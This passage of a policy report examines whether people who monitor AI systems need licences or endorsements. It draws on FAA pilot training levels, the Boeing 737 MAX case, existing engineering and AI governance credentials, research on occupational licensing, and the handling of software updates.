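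| B | Attend a lecture or take a computer course | The software adds a simple new warning |
| C | Practise on a device that simulates one system | Operators have to interpret a range instead of a single forecast |
| D | Practise on a device that simulates flight in real time | The software recommends switching plans during emergencies |
| E | Train in a full flight simulator | The software carries out the plans itself |

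Only Level E can lead to a separate type rating, but the FAA can require that level for new equipment, such as a head-up display, without creating a new rating. This is a useful precedent for AI because a regulator could require demanding practice with one tool without changing the rest of the licence.

The board can also test the training. The manufacturer proposes a course, the board chooses pilots to take it, and examiners check whether those pilots can then fly the aircraft safely. A regulator could test a supplier's course on an AI system in the same way, by having ordinary operators take it and then testing them with planted faults.

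A good safeguard limits Level A to minor changes where safety would not suffer if a pilot forgot the information or never read it. Many AI updates that suppliers announce in release notes would fail this test.

However, an AI endorsement should not be permanent. Pilots can hold a permanent type rating because they must also meet separate requirements for recent experience and, at airlines, take regular checks.

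### When a change seems too small for training

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how differences training can go wrong. MCAS, the software involved, followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but an AI supplier could mislead a regulator about an update much as Boeing did.

MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail. Boeing originally designed it to activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn that airline pilots would not normally make. Boeing later widened the system's speed range from about 60–80% of the speed of sound to 20–80%, which included speeds around take-off and landing.

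Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice that it told the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's airworthiness about the change, but not the separate group that set pilot training. That group provisionally chose Level B training in August 2016. According to the agreement, a senior Boeing pilot discovered the change in a simulator that November, and he and a colleague concealed it from the group. A jury acquitted the senior pilot of fraud in 2022. The group kept Level B and left MCAS out of its report, and US airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention the system.

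Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new versions interchangeably, according to a 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA approved a computer course that it estimated pilots could complete in about two hours.

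On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had cut the power. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another sensor failure, killing 157.

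The design let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS, and better training would not have corrected that. After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to add a procedure for this kind of failure to their manuals. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut the electric power to the stabiliser, but then could not move it by hand at the aircraft's high speed. Simulator practice might have helped them act earlier. In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

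This case shows that a regulator that sets training for AI updates should ask when the software can act, as well as what has changed on the screen. The regulator also needs to hear about late changes directly from the engineers who assess the product. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* explains that when the FAA evaluates training for new airliners, it must now include pilots with different levels of experience from both American and foreign airlines. An AI supplier's own experts would likewise be poor substitutes for the people who will use its product on night shifts.

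### What engineering credentials test

In the United States, states license professional engineers, usually after an engineering degree, about four years of experience and two exams, the second in a field such as power or control systems. A licensed power engineer should be good at judging whether an AI system's switching plan makes physical sense, but may never have studied how a model's accuracy can drift as conditions change. Many states also let engineers work for a manufacturer or utility without a licence.

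NCEES, which writes the exams, introduced one in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. An AI monitoring exam could easily be dropped too if no law required it and employers didn't ask for it.

In Britain, "chartered engineer" is a protected title, but most engineering jobs don't legally require it. Experienced engineers review a candidate's education and work, then interview her about both. They look for sound technical judgment, responsibility and ethical conduct in her own field, which could be machine learning or bridges.

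Holders of either credential have a professional duty to protect the public and to work only within their competence. An engineer who refuses to put an unsafe AI tool into service can cite that duty, although her employer may still overrule her.

Functional safety certificates are more relevant to monitoring AI, because they concern equipment that must act correctly to prevent an accident, such as a system that shuts down an overheating boiler. Many are based on IEC 61508, an international standard that sets four safety integrity levels. At the second level, a shutdown system that operates only occasionally must work more than 99% of the times it is needed.

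TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, runs a typical scheme. Candidates need three years' experience in functional safety and an engineering degree or equivalent standing. They take a course of several days that ends with a written exam. They learn to identify hazards, decide how reliable each safeguard must be, and assess proposed changes. These skills are all useful for setting the limits around an AI system.

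IEC 61508 is hard to apply to machine learning because it controls software faults mainly by requiring engineers to specify what the software should do, then review and test it against that specification. Nobody can write down the right answer for every image or sensor pattern that a learned model might encounter. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three highest safety integrity levels. A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC discusses AI and functional safety in more detail, but it sets no requirements.

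A functional safety engineer is well suited to designing a conventional cut-out that works even if the AI fails, but her certificate doesn't show that she can recognise a failing model from its outputs.

### What AI credentials test

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. The exam has 100 questions, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, and covers the basics of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI. There are no entry requirements, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained* by the training company Training Camp, and IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. That is a reasonable introduction for a compliance officer, but far too little for someone who has to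 decide whether a warning about a power transformer is real.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a more selective certificate in AI audit, the AAIA. Candidates must already hold ISACA's main IT audit credential or a recognised accounting or audit qualification, according to its *How to get AAIA certified*. Once certified, they need ten hours of AI training a year. The 90-question exam covers governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%) and audit techniques (21%), according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*

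Supervision of AI outputs, impacts and decisions is one of seven topics under AI operations. If the topics had equal weight, about six of the exam's 90 questions would be on supervision. Another topic is testing AI, so a certificate holder should know what evidence to ask for. But answering a question about supervision is much easier than noticing one bad output among 500.

A third group of credentials is for auditors who check organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. PECB, a certification company, examines candidates in seven areas, two on AI management systems and five on auditing, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook*. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* also requires lead auditors to have five years of work experience, including two with AI management systems, and 300 hours of auditing them. Someone with no experience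 can pass the same exam and become a PECB "provisional auditor", so employers need to check which title a candidate holds.

These auditors can find that a hospital has no plan for checking its clot-detection software after a scanner change. But even a hospital with an excellent plan could employ a radiologist who follows the software's wrong advice.

| Credential | Entry requirement | Includes machine learning? | Practical test of spotting a failing system? |
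|---|---|---|---|
| Professional or chartered engineer | Education and experience, with exams or a review by other engineers | Only if it belongs to the engineer's field | No |
| Functional safety engineer | Usually engineering education and experience | Usually little | No |
| AIGP | None | Basics and governance | No |
| ISACA's AI audit certificate | Existing audit or accounting credential | Yes, from an auditor's viewpoint | No |
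| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Work and audit experience | Basic concepts | No |

An employer could reasonably ask for some of these credentials when hiring for systemic or compliance oversight, but for real-time oversight, none of them can replace a test on the system itself.

### Britain's planned assurance profession

Britain has gone further than most countries in planning a profession for AI assurance, which means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy and explaining the results to others. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the sector already employs 12,500 people in Britain. But the quality of assurance services is unclear, and firms struggle to find staff with the right mix of technical, legal and auditing skills.

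The government compared three ways to raise standards. It could support schemes that certify or register individual professionals, certify particular methods such as a bias audit, or accredit whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it considered the market too immature for the other two. It also thought it might be too early to set up a regulated professional body.

In June 2026, the government announced a consortium led by BCS, the British professional body for IT. In its first year, the group is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information assessors need from AI companies, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Professional certification or registration could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* described all three tasks as under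 way.

This order is sensible because an exam written before anyone agrees on the necessary skills would mostly test what is easy to ask. Agreeing on them may be hard. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, published by the British accountants' body ICAEW, points out that no one person naturally has all the skills needed to audit such a system. A team may therefore be easier to certify than an individual.

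Even the existing certificates are hard to compare. According to the UK government, no organisation that issued certificates in AI assurance in 2025 had accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation service. But PECB lists a UKAS accreditation for certifying people. That accreditation may be newer than the government's research, or it may cover only PECB's other schemes, so a customer choosing an auditor would have to check.

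The British plans mainly cover outside assessors. They would not create a licence for the operator who watches an AI system during a shift, or give her the power to stop it.

### The case for a new licence

At present, an applicant who has watched a video and one who has spent months practising on real errors can both claim to have been "trained in AI oversight". A licence would set a common minimum. This would especially help a small hospital, which may not know how to test applicants itself.

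A licence could also make it easier for the person monitoring an AI system to refuse an unsafe instruction. If the law required a licensed person to approve the system before use, and she could lose her licence for approving a dangerous one, her manager would find it harder to pressure her. This depends on the company not being able to replace her with someone more willing to approve the system.

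A public register could keep a monitor dismissed for carelessness, such as a remote assistant, from moving from company to company. But it would be unfair to threaten people with losing their licence over an accident they had no time or authority to prevent.

Doctors, air traffic controllers and certified grid operators already have much of this, so the argument for a separate licence is strongest for remote assistants and for the engineers and data scientists who decide whether a system stays in service.

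### The case against

A licensing syllabus would go out of date quickly, because a newer model can lose most of its predecessor's typical weaknesses, as GPT-4o did in mathematics. A candidate who had learned the old weaknesses would distrust the new model in the wrong places. An exam could focus on subjects that change less, such as statistics and automation bias, but it would then show less about whether the candidate can monitor a particular system.

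A separate profession could also distance AI monitors from the process they oversee. A licensed monitor in another building could be as isolated from the operators as FirstEnergy's computer staff were before the 2003 blackout.

A licence can also give false assurance. A manager may stop checking how many errors a licensed monitor catches, even if the monitor passed the exam five years ago on software that the company no longer uses.

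### What licensing does to quality and supply

Research on other occupations gives only modest support for licensing. In *Occupational Licensing* (2015), the White House reviewed 12 studies of quality and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of the 11 studies that examined them.

Teaching is a closer comparison. Angrist and Guryan (2008) studied American states that began requiring teachers to pass a standardised test. Teachers' pay rose, but their quality, judged by educational background, did not. One possible reason is that a test also discourages good candidates who have other job options. A licence for monitoring AI could have the same effect on data scientists, who have many other options.

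Licensing can also reduce the number of workers. Blair and Chung (2019) compared areas on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing cut the labour supply in an occupation by 17–27% on average. An AI monitoring licence might have a smaller effect if employers paid for the training, or a larger one if few people could teach it. Either way, rural hospitals would probably face shortages first.

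The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from midwifery. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied American midwife licensing laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that the laws reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Mistakes could be fatal, many midwives had little formal training, and families could not easily judge their skill.

As in midwifery, mistakes in AI monitoring can kill. But many monitors already have extensive training in their main profession, and an employer can measure their skill with planted faults. None of these studies examined AI monitors, so they can't show whether the job needs its own licence. They do suggest that a regulator should try a practical test for a few high-risk jobs before requiring a new licence for the whole occupation.

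### Who could issue an endorsement?

The body that already controls the job is usually the best one to issue an AI endorsement. NERC could set the standard for AI endorsements in North American control rooms and let utilities run the simulator tests, with an outside examiner present at a sample of them. In European air traffic control, national authorities already approve the schemes for unit endorsements, so they could require those schemes to include an AI exercise. California's DMV could approve the tests that companies use to certify remote assistants for each type of request.

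A medical licence is too broad to carry an endorsement for one product. But American hospitals already grant each doctor "privileges" to perform particular procedures, after reviewing her training and experience. They could also grant privileges to monitor a high-risk AI system, after testing doctors on cases from a professional college. The hospital's accreditor could check the results.

The supplier should provide information on known failures but shouldn't decide who passes, because it would have much the same incentive as Boeing had to promise customers that staff need little training.

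Only systems that could cause serious harm before anyone corrects them should require an endorsement. Requiring one for every digital tool in a hospital would overwhelm its staff.

### What happens after an update?

An endorsement should name the version of the AI system that the monitor used in her test. Before each update, the supplier should disclose any change in what the software can do, when it can act and which errors it tends to make. Once the deployer has compared the two versions' errors, an engineer who doesn't work for the supplier can propose a training level. The body that issues the endorsement should be able to overrule the engineer.

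When the software changes, the monitor's endorsement can carry over if she needs only a notice or some practice with new errors. If software that used to advise starts to act by itself, she should take a new test.

Training operators after every update could become expensive. A utility that gave each of its 60 operators two hours of practice after every monthly update would spend 1,440 staff hours a year on it, nearly one full-time job. Combining the changes into two updates a year would cut this to 240 hours, if each session still took two hours.

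Urgent security fixes can't always wait for training. The utility could install the fix at once but limit the software to giving advice, or require a second person to approve its actions, until the operators have practised.

Some suppliers update their software too often for these arrangements to work. The issuing body could then test a random sample of monitors every month on the version in use, and suspend the endorsement for the whole site if too many miss the planted faults.
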